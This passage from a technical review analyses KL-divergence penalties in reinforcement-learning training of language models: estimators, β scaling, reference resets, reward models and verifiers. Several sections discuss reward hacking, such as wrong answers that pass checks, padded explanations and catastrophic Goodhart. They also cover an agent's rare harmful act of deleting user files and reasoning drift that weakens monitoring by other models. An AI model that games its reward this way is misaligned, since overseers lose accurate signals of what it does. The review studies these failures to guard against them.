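| A, more common than in the reference | −0.260 | 0 | −0.250 | −0.010 |
| B, rarer than in the reference | +0.217 | 0 | +0.250 | −0.033 |
| C, equally common | +0.043 | 0 | 0 | +0.043 |

In the last column, the penalty makes token B even rarer. K3 is never negative, so a rollout that contains B loses reward even though the policy already picks B too rarely. K1 is negative for B, so subtracting it gives the rollout a bonus.

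Whether the penalty goes in the reward or the loss also matters because an early token affects everything after it and may lead into text where the policy and the reference differ widely. A penalty in the loss usually treats each position separately and ignores the effect on later tokens, so even K2 gives only part of the gradient for a whole response. K1 in the reward includes the divergence of the whole rollout.

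These differences are small while the policy stays near the reference, where the forward and reverse divergences are nearly equal. Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the 7,500 MATH problems and found that K3 in the loss and the correct per-token gradient gave similar results at β = 0.001. Runs with larger β reached the same training reward at a smaller KL divergence, which directly supports the second premise. K1 in the loss was the least efficient at every β.

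Tang and Munos then trained an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one by minimising only the divergence, so the two started far apart. Putting the K3 estimator in the loss did little to reduce the divergence. The correct per-token gradient reduced it, and the whole-response gradient reduced it faster. They suspect that the choice of gradient will also matter in long reinforcement-learning runs, where the policy can move a long way. Training for hundreds of passes over a small task pool is probably such a run.

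### The four versions in training

*A Comedy of Estimators* (2025), a study led from the Mila institute in Montreal, compared the K1 and K3 estimators, each in the reward and in the loss. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the MATH problems, with fresh rollouts for every update and β values from 0.05 to 1.

| Version | Expected gradient | Result |
|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | Correct | Stable, with the best scores |
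| K3 in the loss | Forward divergence at each token | Stable, with lower scores |
| K1 in the loss | Zero | Often unstable, otherwise like no penalty |
| K3 in the reward | Wrong | Partial or complete collapse at every β |

At β = 0.05, both models scored higher with K1 in the reward, which gives the correct gradient, than with K3 in the loss. Qwen's relative gain was 6.2% on mathematics, the trained subject, and 19.1% on college physics, chemistry and biology. Llama gained more on mathematics (15.9%) than on the other subjects (3.7%).

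The science tests contain only a few hundred questions in total. More importantly, the study compares the two penalties with each other and with the untrained model, but not with a model trained without a penalty, so it can't show that either penalty protects abilities better than no penalty would. The study also didn't measure pass@k.

In the Qwen runs, K1 in the reward scored better than K3 in the loss, but it also led to lower entropy and a larger forward divergence from the starting model. Forward divergence was the best predictor of forgetting in Shenfeld and colleagues' small experiment, yet here it would have favoured K3 in the loss, the version that scored worse. *A Comedy of Estimators* does not explain the difference in scores. By entropy, the usual measure of narrowing, the higher-scoring version was also the narrower one, so a correct gradient does not make the third premise hold.

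The evidence is mixed on the fourth premise, that the policy can still learn the task. Both stable versions learned, but scores fell as β rose. On a separate task, predicting the inputs or outputs of short programs, Qwen3-4B-Instruct did better with no penalty than in any of the versions that used β = 0.1.

The penalty was more useful with stale rollouts. The researchers trained the 4-billion-parameter model on Countdown, a number puzzle, at asynchrony levels of 5, 10 and 20, with β = 0.005. Training was unstable without a penalty but stable with K1 in the reward or K3 in the loss. The same held for Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics at a level of 10. None of the four versions has an exactly correct gradient on stale samples, so a penalty can evidently stabilise training even when it doesn't optimise the stated objective. These results are weak evidence of how well the anchor preserves general behaviour.

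### What a given β means

The same β can mean a strong penalty in one run and a negligible one in another, partly because reward scales differ. *DAPO* (2025), a report on an open training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, gives correct answers +1 and wrong ones −1. If the trainer uses these rewards without rescaling them, the gap between a correct and a wrong answer is 2, and any β has half the effect it would have with rewards of 1 and 0.

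Dividing by the group's standard deviation, as GRPO does, removes this dependence on scale but introduces a dependence on the success rate. When the penalty is in the loss, the division enlarges only the reward term, so β has half its nominal strength on a prompt the policy solves half the time and a tenth on one it solves 99% of the time.

With the penalty in the reward, GRPO divides the penalty too, which causes a different problem. In a group of all-correct rollouts, the penalties are the only thing that distinguishes one rollout from another. The advantage becomes

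−(KL estimate − group mean) / group standard deviation of the KL estimates

and β cancels out. A β of 0.0001 then pushes as hard as a β of 1. On a small pool that the policy has nearly mastered, most groups are all correct, so a trainer who moves the penalty into the reward should also drop the division. Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO, leaves it out.

The code may sum the penalty over tokens or average it. Suppose a 1,000-token response diverges by 0.01 nats per token, or 10 nats in total. At β = 0.04, subtracting the sum lowers the reward by 0.4, while subtracting the average lowers it by 0.0004. The theoretical objective uses the sum. GRPO's original loss averages both the reward term and the penalty over the tokens of each response, so averaging doesn't change the balance between them.

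Published values of the coefficient β span four orders of magnitude. At the low end, *Scaling Up RL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues at NVIDIA, 2025) used 0.0001 in an unusually long training run. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) used 0.005 in experiments that rewarded a model for its own certainty instead of for answers that a checker accepted. The last column of the table gives 1/β, the largest divergence whose penalty the reward for one correct answer can offset, if rewards are 0 or 1, the penalty is a sum, and there is no division by the standard deviation.

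| Training run | β | Divergence worth one correct answer (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| *A Comedy of Estimators*, fresh rollouts | 0.05 to 1 | 20 to 1 |
| *DeepSeekMath* | 0.04 | 25 |
| *A Comedy of Estimators*, stale rollouts | 0.005 | 200 |
| *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* | 0.005 | 200 |
| Wang and colleagues, Tan and colleagues | 0.001 | 1,000 |
| Liu and colleagues | 0.0001 | 10,000 |
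| *DAPO*, Jin and colleagues, Chen and colleagues | 0 | No limit |

Liu and colleagues limited the context to 8,096 tokens for most of their run. Over a response of that length, 10,000 nats is 1.2 nats per token, four times the distance at which the models in Sabbaghi and colleagues' safety study had nearly lost their helpfulness. A β of 0.0001 therefore doesn't usefully limit how far the policy drifts. The penalty can still slow the drift, and it can dominate the updates once every response in most groups is correct and the reward no longer drives them.

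β alone doesn't determine how far the policy moves from the reference, so a trainer who wants a particular distance has to measure it during the run and adjust β. The measurement should use K1 or the exact next-token divergence, since K3 can fail to detect that the policy has stopped producing an answer.

### The case for dropping the penalty

*DAPO* argues briefly for removing the KL term when training a model to reason at length. The term keeps the policy close to the initial model, which developers want when they use human preferences to adjust a model's behaviour. During long reasoning training, however, the policy can diverge a great deal from the initial model, so *DAPO* concludes that the restriction "is not necessary".

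The premise is plausible. DAPO allows responses of up to 20,480 tokens. At 0.01 nats per token, a response of that length diverges by 205 nats. With β = 0.04, the penalty would be 8.2, far more than the 2-point difference in reward between a right answer and a wrong one. But this is an argument for a smaller β, such as 0.0001, which would reduce the penalty to 0.02. A large change in the policy during training also doesn't show that nothing of value is lost.

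DAPO's experiments don't settle the question either. Its results table starts with ordinary GRPO, which scores 30% on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, and adds five techniques one at a time to reach 50%. Removing the KL penalty is not one of the five, so the table doesn't show the effect of removing it. A mathematics competition also couldn't reveal forgetting in other subjects.

Other developers also dropped the KL penalty. *UloRL* (2025), a method for training on very long outputs, adopted this change and two other techniques from DAPO. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, cite the 2025 reports on GLM-4.5 and Olmo as further examples. They explain the trend by noting that the penalty slows training and may not improve performance. According to *A Comedy of Estimators*, Prime-RL,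 a public training library, seems to have removed its KL loss term entirely. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (May 2026) still describes GRPO with the penalty as the dominant algorithm.

It is harder to establish what the largest laboratories do in 2026. DAPO observes that the public accounts of OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 conceal key training details, and the 2026 papers still cite reports from 2025 as their examples of dropping the penalty.

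Ackermann and colleagues accept removing the KL penalty for rule-based rewards but warn that doing so makes reward hacking more likely when a trained model does the scoring. They instead penalise the squared length of the reward's gradient, which steers training towards policies whose reward hardly changes when their parameters change slightly. Their theory is that a policy exploiting a flaw in the scorer usually loses much of its reward under such changes. They report that this method beat a KL penalty in training on human preferences and in training on mathematics with either a rule-based checker or a language model as judge.

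The theory behind the method assumes continuous outputs, but text is discrete, and the method can't detect a broad, flat region where the scorer is wrong. It may replace the anchor as a guard against hacking, but because it uses no reference model, nothing in it favours the starting model's behaviour on other tasks.

### NVIDIA's reply

Liu and colleagues kept a small penalty when they trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B for roughly 16,000 GPU-hours on about 136,000 problems in mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. In their view, the argument for dropping the penalty often applies to base models that have had no supervised fine-tuning. Their starting model could already write coherent solutions, so staying near it had some value.

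They compared GRPO without a penalty to three alternatives, which were a KL penalty with a β of 0.0001, the raised upper clipping bound from DAPO, and an adjustable entropy bonus. Entropy fell sharply without a penalty, and all three alternatives reduced the fall to varying degrees. The final recipe combined the penalty with the raised bound. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* found a similar, limited benefit in the same starting model, reporting that a β of 0.005 "moderately mitigates" collapse.

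These results show that a small penalty can slow the loss of token entropy, but they don't show that it keeps answers varied. Wu and colleagues tested ProRL, which NVIDIA released from this line of work, and found that its final answers had become much less varied despite the penalty. The same happened with DAPO's model, which was trained without one.

### Resetting the reference

Liu and colleagues found that even with a β of 0.0001, the KL term could dominate the loss as training went on and shrink the updates. The divergence also sometimes spiked. One possible cause is the K3 estimator they used in the loss. If the policy samples a token that it gives a probability of 0.00001 and the reference gives 0.5, K3 jumps to about 50,000.

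To solve this, they replaced the reference with a recent copy of the policy and cleared the optimizer's stored state whenever validation scores fell or stopped improving. In one case, extending the first run without a reset led to a sharp drop in scores on Codeforces programming problems, while resetting and continuing allowed scores to improve again. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the new reference from that of clearing the optimizer state, and later resets often coincided with new data, a changed reward or more rollouts per prompt.

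Ackermann and colleagues tested resets on a summarisation task and found that they led to flatter regions where the reward model was more accurate. That is some evidence that resets do more than loosen the penalty. Loosening it is nonetheless their main effect on the objective. If the first round reaches its optimum, it ends at a policy proportional to

π_ref exp(R/β)

The second round uses this policy as its reference and multiplies by exp(R/β) again, which gives

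π_ref exp(2R/β)

After k rounds, the target is the same as for a single run with the original reference and a penalty coefficient of β/k. For the task that the original reference solves 10% of the time, with β = 1, the optimal policy succeeds 23% of the time after one round and 99.96% after ten.

Resetting the reference removes any fixed limit on the policy's distance from the original model. Suppose the original gives two correct answers a probability of 50% each, and every round ends about 0.1 nats from its own reference. The first round can raise one answer's probability to 72%, the second to 90%, and the third to 99.9%. The policy is then 0.69 nats from the original, although the measured divergence never rose much above 0.1. Clipping also sets no fixed limit on the distance from the original.

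A reset also makes the penalty preserve any drift that has already happened. If the probability ratio between two correct answers has drifted from 9:1 to 99:1, the new reference contains the 99:1 ratio, and the penalty then works against a return to 9:1. Before a reset, a trainer can therefore check pass@k and the exact divergence from the original model, and keep a copy of the original for later comparisons. These precautions matter more on a small pool, where repeated passes make such drift more likely. NVIDIA's pool was large and varied, so its success with resets may not carry over to a small one.

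### Averaged references and exempt tokens

A trainer can also move the reference a small part of the way towards the policy after every update, instead of replacing it all at once. The reference's weights are then a running average of the policy's past weights, with recent versions counting most. This avoids sudden changes in the penalty, but it doesn't restore the limit on total distance.

A KL penalty measured against a moving average of the policy's weights resists fast changes but allows slow ones, and drift on a small pool can be slow and steady. In the earlier example, two answers start out equally likely and every update raises one answer's logit by 0.01. If the reference closes 1% of the gap at each step, its logit settles about 1 below the policy's, under the approximation that averaging weights also averages logits. After 1,000 steps, the policy is 0.69 nats from the original model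 but only about 0.00003 nats from the averaged reference.

Another approach is to keep the original reference but relax the penalty at selected tokens. In *Ignore the KL Penalty!*, Vassoyan, Beau and Plaud (2025) studied a small language model on a simple arithmetic task and found that a few "critical tokens" strongly affected the outcome. Modifying the KL penalty to favour exploration at those tokens made training more efficient.

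This addresses the fourth premise, which is hardest to meet on problems that the reference rarely solves. If a single unlikely token makes the solution rare, exempting that token removes most of the KL penalty for learning the solution and keeps the rest of the response anchored to the reference.

Relaxing the penalty at critical tokens may reduce variety, because these tokens often determine both whether an answer is right and which of several right answers the policy gives. Cui and colleagues' KL-Cov does nearly the opposite by applying its penalty only to the tokens that contribute most to the loss of entropy. An arithmetic task with a single correct result can't show whether relaxing the penalty at critical tokens makes a policy drop alternative solutions.

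## When a KL anchor fails

A KL anchor can fail to protect a model even with a correct estimator and a fixed reference. In the agent run on 363 tasks, performance fell from the second pass on despite a KL term. A faulty estimator can undo an anchor, and so can an objective whose optimum is already narrow. An anchor can also fail because it covers too few prompts or limits only the average KL, or because the reward or the reference model is flawed.

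### Prompts outside the pool

The penalty is an average over rollouts on the pool's tasks. If the policy matches the reference on all of those tasks, the penalty and its gradient are zero, however much the policy has changed on other prompts. Shared weights give the penalty some indirect effect on those other prompts, so pulling the policy back on mathematics may also pull it back on medical questions, but the objective doesn't require this.

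One remedy is a second penalty on other prompts, so that training maximises

average reward − β × KL on the pool − β′ × KL on other prompts

The extra prompts need no checker, because the penalty uses only the probabilities that the two models assign. A trainer with 256 checkable tasks can therefore anchor the policy on thousands of ordinary requests.

In *Natural Language Actor-Critic*, Hong, Liu and colleagues (2025) tried such a penalty on an agent in which one language model played several roles under different prompts. The model chose actions, predicted and criticised their results, and rewrote the actions in light of the criticism. Training never explicitly updated the model for two of its roles, rewriting actions and writing the critic's training targets. It became steadily worse at following the instructions for these roles, and the training score eventually collapsed to 0 in every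 run.

The researchers then penalised divergence from the initial model on the prompts for each of the two roles. The penalties prevented the collapse and allowed longer training, but the extra iterations did not significantly improve final performance. By default, the researchers therefore omit the penalties and stop training early.

The experiment shows that a penalty can protect behaviour that the main training loss ignores. It was a favourable case, though, because training depended on the two neglected roles, so damage to them lowered the training score. The researchers also knew which prompts to protect. By contrast, if a policy trained on mathematics becomes worse at refusing harmful requests, its reward does not change. Hong and colleagues also trained the agent to imitate its rewritten actions instead of using a policy gradient, so the result may not carry over exactly to policy-gradient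 training.

An older remedy, PPO-ptx from Ouyang and colleagues, uses ordinary text in place of a reference model. As Ackermann and colleagues describe it, the method trains the policy to reproduce samples of pretraining data alongside the reinforcement learning, so that the policy does not get worse on standard language benchmarks. Raising the average log probability of those samples is equivalent to minimising the forward KL divergence from the data to the policy. This helps preserve what the model learned in pretraining, but pretraining text probably contains few examples of habits that developers add later, such as refusing dangerous requests. Stored responses from the reference model would cover those habits better.

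Researchers who train image generators have reached a similar view. The survey *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026) describes DDRL, a method that regularises training with data. The survey reports tests using over a million GPU-hours and 10,000 human evaluations, and concludes that regularising with data is critical for preventing reward hacking at large scale.

Someone still has to choose the prompts. If one prompt in a thousand mentions a grader, a random set of 500 has a 61% chance of containing none that do.

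A penalty can also appear to work only because it stops the model from learning anything. *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) describes a test that would detect this. The paper fine-tunes a model on narrow sets of harmful examples about code, law, medicine and security, then measures misalignment on general questions, whether each defence blocks the narrow behaviour, and whether it slows learning on harmless datasets. The same three measurements would suit a test of a KL anchor on a small pool.

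### Rare acts

Suppose an agent deletes a user's files in one episode out of 10,000 before training and in one out of 100 afterwards. The act has become a hundred times as common, but the KL divergence is only

0.01 ln(0.01/0.0001) + 0.99 ln(0.99/0.9999) = 0.036 nats

At β = 0.04, the penalty for this change is 0.0014, compared with a reward of 1 for completing a task. The next table compares it with a useful improvement.

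| Change | Reverse KL (nats) | Forward KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| A harmful act rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100 | 0.036 | 0.009 |
| A harmful act rises from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 | 0.082 | 0.010 |
| The success rate on a task rises from 10% to 90% | 1.76 | 1.76 |

The useful change increases the KL divergence nearly fifty times as much as the first harmful one, so a limit tight enough to block the harmful change would also block almost all learning. The forward KL divergence works even less well, because it barely increases when the policy starts doing something the reference almost never did.

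A small flaw in the reward is enough to cause the increase. If episodes with the harmful act earn g more reward than the others, the optimal policy under the KL penalty multiplies the odds of the act by exp(g/β). A hundredfold increase in the odds requires a g of about 0.18 at β = 0.04, but only 0.005 at β = 0.001. A run that samples 256 tasks 2,000 times each would include about 50 such episodes even if the act stayed at its original rate, so training would have many chances to reinforce it.

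A direct count detects the change better than an average divergence does. At a rate of 1 in 100, a sample of 10,000 episodes would contain about 100 cases. Confirming that the rate is still as low as 1 in 10,000 takes a larger sample, since about 30,000 episodes are needed for a 95% chance of seeing even one case.

Trainers can also penalise destructive actions directly. *RLVP* (2026) reports that this cut such actions to a sixth of their level under outcome-only rewards, and that the ranges for the two methods did not overlap across five random seeds. The penalised policy also issued more productive commands, so it had not become safer simply by doing less.

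The paper sets four conditions for such a penalty:

- It should apply to a specific action that a program can detect, not to a lack of progress.
- The outcome reward should remain the main reason to complete the task.
- The policy should earn credit for taking the acceptable action instead.
- The policy should be able to find that action early in training and have difficulty gaming the credit for it.

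These conditions limit the method to acts that someone has foreseen. A KL anchor also covers unforeseen acts, but it barely penalizes rare acts.

### Extreme errors in the reward

Many trainers rely on a KL penalty to limit the damage from a wrong reward, assuming that errors stay small near the reference model. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) that this assumption can fail completely. They write the reward as U = V + X, where V is a response's true quality and X is the error.

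Suppose the reference model produces a certain output once in 10 billion attempts, and the reward overrates that output by 10,000. A policy that produces it 1% of the time and otherwise matches the reference has a KL divergence of only 0.17 nats from the reference. Its average reward is 100 higher, but its true quality is almost unchanged. The KL penalty would cancel that gain only if its coefficient β were above 570.

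The theorem covers *heavy-tailed* errors, for which the probability of an error above x falls more slowly than any exponential. In symbols, exp(sx) × Pr(X > x) grows without limit as x increases, for every positive s. With such errors, a policy can have an arbitrarily high average reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference.

The proof constructs them by picking a threshold t and raising the probability of an error above t to c/t, where c is any fixed number. The average error then rises by roughly c or more, because a probability of c/t multiplies errors larger than t. The KL divergence is approximately

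(c/t) ln [ (c/t) / Pr(X > t) ]

The next table shows exact values for c = 1 and two kinds of error. In the power-law case, the reference produces an error above t with probability 1/t³. In the exponential case, which is *light-tailed*, the probability is exp(−t).

| Threshold t | New probability of an error above t | KL, power-law tail (nats) | KL, exponential tail (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 0.082 | 0.94 |
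| 10,000 | 0.01% | 0.0017 | 1.00 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0001% | 0.00003 | 1.00 |

In every row, the policy raises the average error by at least about 1. With a power-law tail, it can do this while its distance from the reference shrinks toward zero. With an exponential tail, the distance levels off at 1 nat. Kwa and colleagues extend the result to language models, assuming that the reward depends only on the finished text. If true quality is light-tailed, a policy can then earn unlimited reward while its quality approaches a value no higher than the reference's.

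The theorem shows that such policies exist, but not that training will find them. An output with a probability of one in 10 billion has about a 1 in 20,000 chance of appearing even once in 512,000 rollouts. The policy would have to reach it through a series of more likely outputs that also earn extra reward. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that the outcome depends on how training proceeds.

### Ordinary errors can still mislead

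Light-tailed errors are safer if they are independent of quality. The optimal policy under a KL penalty then reweights quality V by exp(V/β) and error X by exp(X/β), and neither reweighting affects the other. Lowering β therefore keeps improving quality, as long as quality has no upper limit and the average of exp(U/β), where U = V + X, stays finite.

Independence is a strong assumption. Suppose quality follows a standard normal distribution. The reward makes errors with a variance of 4 on responses with quality between −1 and 1, and none on the rest. The errors average zero at every level of quality. Yet as β falls, the optimal policy's average quality approaches 1 and stays there, because the overrated middling responses outscore the excellent ones. (Kwa and colleagues use this example for selection by ever higher rewards and give the limit as 0. Direct calculation gives 1 there too, but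 either way quality stops improving.)

They also scored 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens with each of two reward models, a small one based on Pythia 1.4B and the larger Starling 7B-alpha. With Starling, they also scored 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model. The rewards looked light-tailed, although Starling's results on random text were ambiguous.

They then searched for sequences that Starling would score as highly as possible. A policy that produced the highest-scoring sequence 1% of the time would move 13.35 nats from the Llama model and gain less than 0.03 in average reward. These models therefore showed no sign of the catastrophic case. However, the search covered only a tiny fraction of possible texts, and a light-tailed reward suggests, but does not prove, that the errors are light-tailed.

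Kwa and colleagues suggest bounding the reward so that it cannot have a heavy tail. They warn that bounding causes problems when the true stakes are heavy-tailed. For example, a trading agent with bounded rewards would have no reason to distinguish a large loss from a ruinous one.

### Wrong answers that pass the check

A pass-or-fail reward is bounded, so a wrong answer that passes the check has to become common before it raises the average reward much. But the KL anchor doesn't distinguish such an answer from a correct one that has the same probability under the reference model.

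Suppose the reference solves a task in 10% of attempts and passes the checker with a wrong answer in another 1%. At β = 1, the optimal policy solves it 23% of the time and passes with a wrong answer 2.3% of the time. At β = 0.1, the figures are 91% and 9.1%. In both cases, one accepted response in eleven is wrong, so a stronger penalty reduces wrong answers that pass only by reducing correct ones in the same proportion.

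*Wrong the Same Way* (2026) starts from this property of the optimum and examines practical training, which takes gradient steps on shared weights, often with little or no KL penalty. Hacking rose with "universality", which apparently means how widely the same wrong response passes across prompts. The pattern held in three training setups at every learning rate where training converged, although the rate determined whether hacking grew or shrank overall. Giving each prompt its own copy of the model removed the effect. A small pool of similar tasks may therefore be risky if one trick works on many of them, because every success then reinforces the same behavior.

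A policy can exploit a check that has no extreme rewards. In the experiment by Arunkumar and colleagues, the policy did this by padding its explanations. A second flawed check, with a different structure, led to even more hacking.

If the anchor fails, a trainer can audit accepted responses. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) models the growth of hacking using a continuous version of gradient training and works out when reward can rise while correctness falls. In its experiments on simple one-step decision problems, audit-based corrections reduced hacking and increased correctness. An audit adds information about which accepted responses are wrong, whereas a KL penalty only compares the policy's probabilities with the reference's.

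### The true score at a given distance

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) is the classic experiment on KL penalties and wrong rewards. It used one reward model's score, called the gold score, as a stand-in for true human preferences, and trained policies on a less accurate proxy. Runs with different KL penalties followed the same curve of gold score against KL divergence. A stronger penalty made a run settle at an earlier point on the curve, which had the same effect as stopping an unpenalised run early.

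The penalty also widened the gap between the proxy score and the gold score, so the researchers set it to zero in all their other reinforcement-learning experiments. They warned that the result might be particularly sensitive to the training settings. Since the gold score covered only the trained task, early stopping and a KL penalty could still have affected other abilities differently.

Preference-training methods that skip the separate reward model show a similar rise and fall. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted their win rates, as judged by GPT-4, with the formula from the earlier work:

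gain = d × (a − b ln d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence and a and b are constants. The gain is largest at d = exp(a/b − 1) and returns to zero at e times that value. In terms of KL divergence, the whole benefit has therefore disappeared by 7.4 times the best distance, whatever the constants are. The typical error was half that of a quadratic curve.

The paper also found that models with a smaller KL budget relied more on simple features such as length. A tight anchor may make some kinds of hacking more likely, because writing a longer answer is an easy way to raise the reward without moving far from the reference model. Correcting for length did not fix over-optimization and may have made it worse.

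More recent methods are designed to control the direction of each update as well as the distance. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) varied β while training a billion-parameter model to summarise posts. Larger values kept the policy closer to the reference but restricted exploration. The paper's method, SignCert-PO, suppresses updates where the reward model is unreliable, and reached the highest peak gold score at a moderate distance. In the same setting, SignCert-PO had a win rate of 60%, compared with about 6% for a method that used an ensemble of three reward models.

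GARDO, a method for image generators described in *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models*, also targets unreliable rewards. It penalizes only samples whose reward is uncertain and separately rewards variety within each batch. But it moves the reference along with the policy, so there is no fixed limit on how far the policy can move in total.

### A pessimistic reward instead of a penalty

Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, argue that a trainer can drop the KL penalty if the reward model itself is cautious. They first train an ordinary reward model on human preferences, then fine-tune it against a simple opponent. The opponent samples several responses from a base model and keeps the one with the highest reward. The fine-tuning minimises

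(opponent's average reward − average reward of a fixed comparison policy) + weight × error in predicting human preferences

The first part lowers the reward of responses that score well only under the current reward model. The second part keeps the first from lowering rewards so far that they contradict the human judgments. The trainer can then optimise a policy against the finished reward model without any penalty.

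On a summarisation task, picking responses with the new reward model raised the win rate against human-written summaries from 32.0% to 39.2%. A policy trained on that reward model using PPO with no KL penalty also performed well, even though it ended far from the training data distribution. On film reviews, where the true reward was available, that method significantly outscored the others.

These results are good evidence that a large KL divergence is not harmful in itself, and that an anchor can rule out good policies along with bad ones. The theoretical guarantee applies only to policies whose responses the preference data cover. The results concern only performance on the trained task, so a pessimistic reward may replace the anchor for preventing reward hacking but not for preserving other abilities.

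### A narrow or flawed reference

An anchor holds the policy to the reference model's faults as well as its strengths. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (Rudner, Lu and colleagues, 2022) studied an extreme case in robot control. The reference was a neural network trained on a few expert demonstrations. For each situation, it gave a bell curve over possible movements, with a mean and a standard deviation.

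Away from the demonstrations, the network should have been unsure what to do. Instead, its standard deviation collapsed almost to zero around movements that were often poor. The KL divergence between two bell curves with means μ and μ₀ and standard deviations σ and σ₀ is

ln(σ₀/σ) + [σ² + (μ − μ₀)²] / (2σ₀²) − ½

where the subscript marks the reference. If σ = 0.5 and the means differ by 0.5, the divergence is 0.5 nats for σ₀ = 0.5, 97 for σ₀ = 0.05, and about 10,000 for σ₀ = 0.005. The gradient also grows with 1/σ₀², which made training slow and unstable.

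Setting a minimum standard deviation would stop the explosion, but the KL anchor would still pull the policy towards poor movements. The researchers instead used a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows with distance from its data. With this reference, KL-regularised training significantly outperformed leading methods on walking and hand-manipulation tasks.

The problem is milder in language models because the penalty on a response grows only with the logarithm of its rarity. If earlier training has cut a correct solution's probability from one in a thousand to one in a trillion, the KL divergence needed to use that solution every time rises from 6.9 to 27.6 nats. At β = 0.04, the penalty would be 1.1, more than the reward of 1, so the anchor would preserve the earlier loss of variety. A trainer can check for this before training by measuring the reference's pass@k.

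The reference may also have learned to exploit the verifier. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* cites work by Khalifa and colleagues in which reinforcement learning amplified hacks that a model had learned during earlier fine-tuning. If half of the reference's accepted responses are hacks, half of the optimal policy's accepted responses will also be hacks, at any β. A very strong penalty would stop the policy from hacking more often than the reference does, but would also stop it from solving more tasks. It is better to find and remove the hacking behavior before using that model as the reference.

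### Drift in the language of reasoning

Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, make a broader claim, that training cannot limit how far a model's reasoning departs from human language without also limiting its reward. They define *language drift* as the average, over prompts, of

KL(human ‖ policy)

where both distributions cover the reasoning and the answer together. This is a forward divergence, and it compares the policy with people instead of with an earlier model.

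Their theorems assume a finite vocabulary, finite lengths, and a reward that depends only on the final answer. They also assume that people, the supervised training data and every model give every possible text a nonzero probability. The distribution that determines which answer is correct also gives every answer a nonzero probability, but some answers are more likely than others.

- Theorem 1 places no upper limit on language drift in reinforcement learning. The proof mixes the starting model with a policy that always writes the least human-like reasoning and then the best answer. As that policy's share of the mixture approaches 1, reward never falls below its starting level, while drift grows without limit.
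- Theorem 2 gives supervised fine-tuning a finite limit, provided that its training loss never rises. The loss penalises the model for abandoning texts in the training data, and under the assumptions those data include every text that people might write.
- Theorem 3 concerns the maximum reward available within a given amount of drift. However much drift a trainer allows, allowing enough more raises that maximum. Perfect reward would require zero probability on every answer but the best one, which makes the divergence infinite.

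The theorems follow from these definitions, but they show less about readable reasoning than the paper suggests. A policy that always wrote the same clear English solution would also have nearly infinite drift, because it would give almost no probability to anything else people might write. The measure therefore counts narrowing as language drift, even when every word is legible. The finite limit for supervised training can also be very large, since it depends on the largest ratio between the human and training probabilities of any text.

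Theorem 3 also does not show that the trade-off is steep. Suppose people get a type of question wrong 10% of the time, and a policy makes fewer errors but otherwise reasons as they do.

| Policy's error rate | Language drift (nats) | KL(policy ‖ human) (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | 0 |
| 1% | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.1% | 0.37 | 0.10 |
| One in a million | 1.06 | 0.105 |
| 0 | Infinite | 0.105 |

Drift becomes infinite only when the error rate reaches zero, and at an error rate of one in a million it is barely more than 1 nat. The usual KL anchor measures drift in the opposite direction, in which eliminating errors takes only 0.105 nats. Moving the policy further would not increase the reward, so the theorem does not apply to this anchor.

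Sullivan and Koller accept that they have not established how steep the trade-off is. They argue that it matters most on tasks that people struggle to solve. They say a policy that keeps human-like reasoning on these tasks would write wrong reasoning followed by right answers, so the words would no longer mean what they used to. But people may occasionally write correct reasoning on such tasks, and a policy could make that reasoning more common without changing the meaning of any word.

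### The experiments on language drift

Sullivan and Koller trained three small base models on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, with five random seeds for each model and method. The reinforcement-learning runs used the DAPO algorithm. To measure legibility, they cut off each piece of reasoning at ten points and asked three other models to guess the final answer without seeing the question. A guess counted as right if it matched the trained model's answer, whether or not that answer was correct.

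The last column of the table summarises how much more legible the reasoning was after reinforcement learning than after supervised fine-tuning, for checkpoints with similar accuracy. Negative values mean that the reasoning was less legible after reinforcement learning.

| Model | Accuracy before training, first or last answer | After reinforcement learning | After supervised fine-tuning | Difference in legibility |
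|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 8% | 23% | 32% | −0.28 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 3% | 12% | 24% | −0.18 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 61% | 79% | 63% | +0.01 |

The untrained models often answered the question and then invented another, so the second column counts a correct answer in either the first or the last position. Most of Qwen's measured gain came from learning to stop after its first answer. Llama and Gemma had to learn more, and their reasoning, unlike Qwen's, became less legible than after supervised training. Sullivan and Koller take this as evidence that drift arises when a task is new to the model.

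They also tested how well models from different training runs could interpret one another's reasoning. For Llama and Gemma, models trained by reinforcement learning did worse at this than models trained by supervision. The reinforcement learning runs had apparently drifted in different directions, so a second model trained on the same tasks may not reliably monitor the first.

The experiment supports the link between new tasks and drift, but only one of the three models, Qwen, had already learned the task, so other differences between Qwen and the other two could explain the result. The experiment also compares reinforcement learning with supervised training on annotated solutions, which teaches a model to write in their style, so it doesn't show how far reinforcement learning changed legibility from the starting point. The reinforcement-learning runs made only one or two passes over the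 data, so the results don't show what happens over hundreds.

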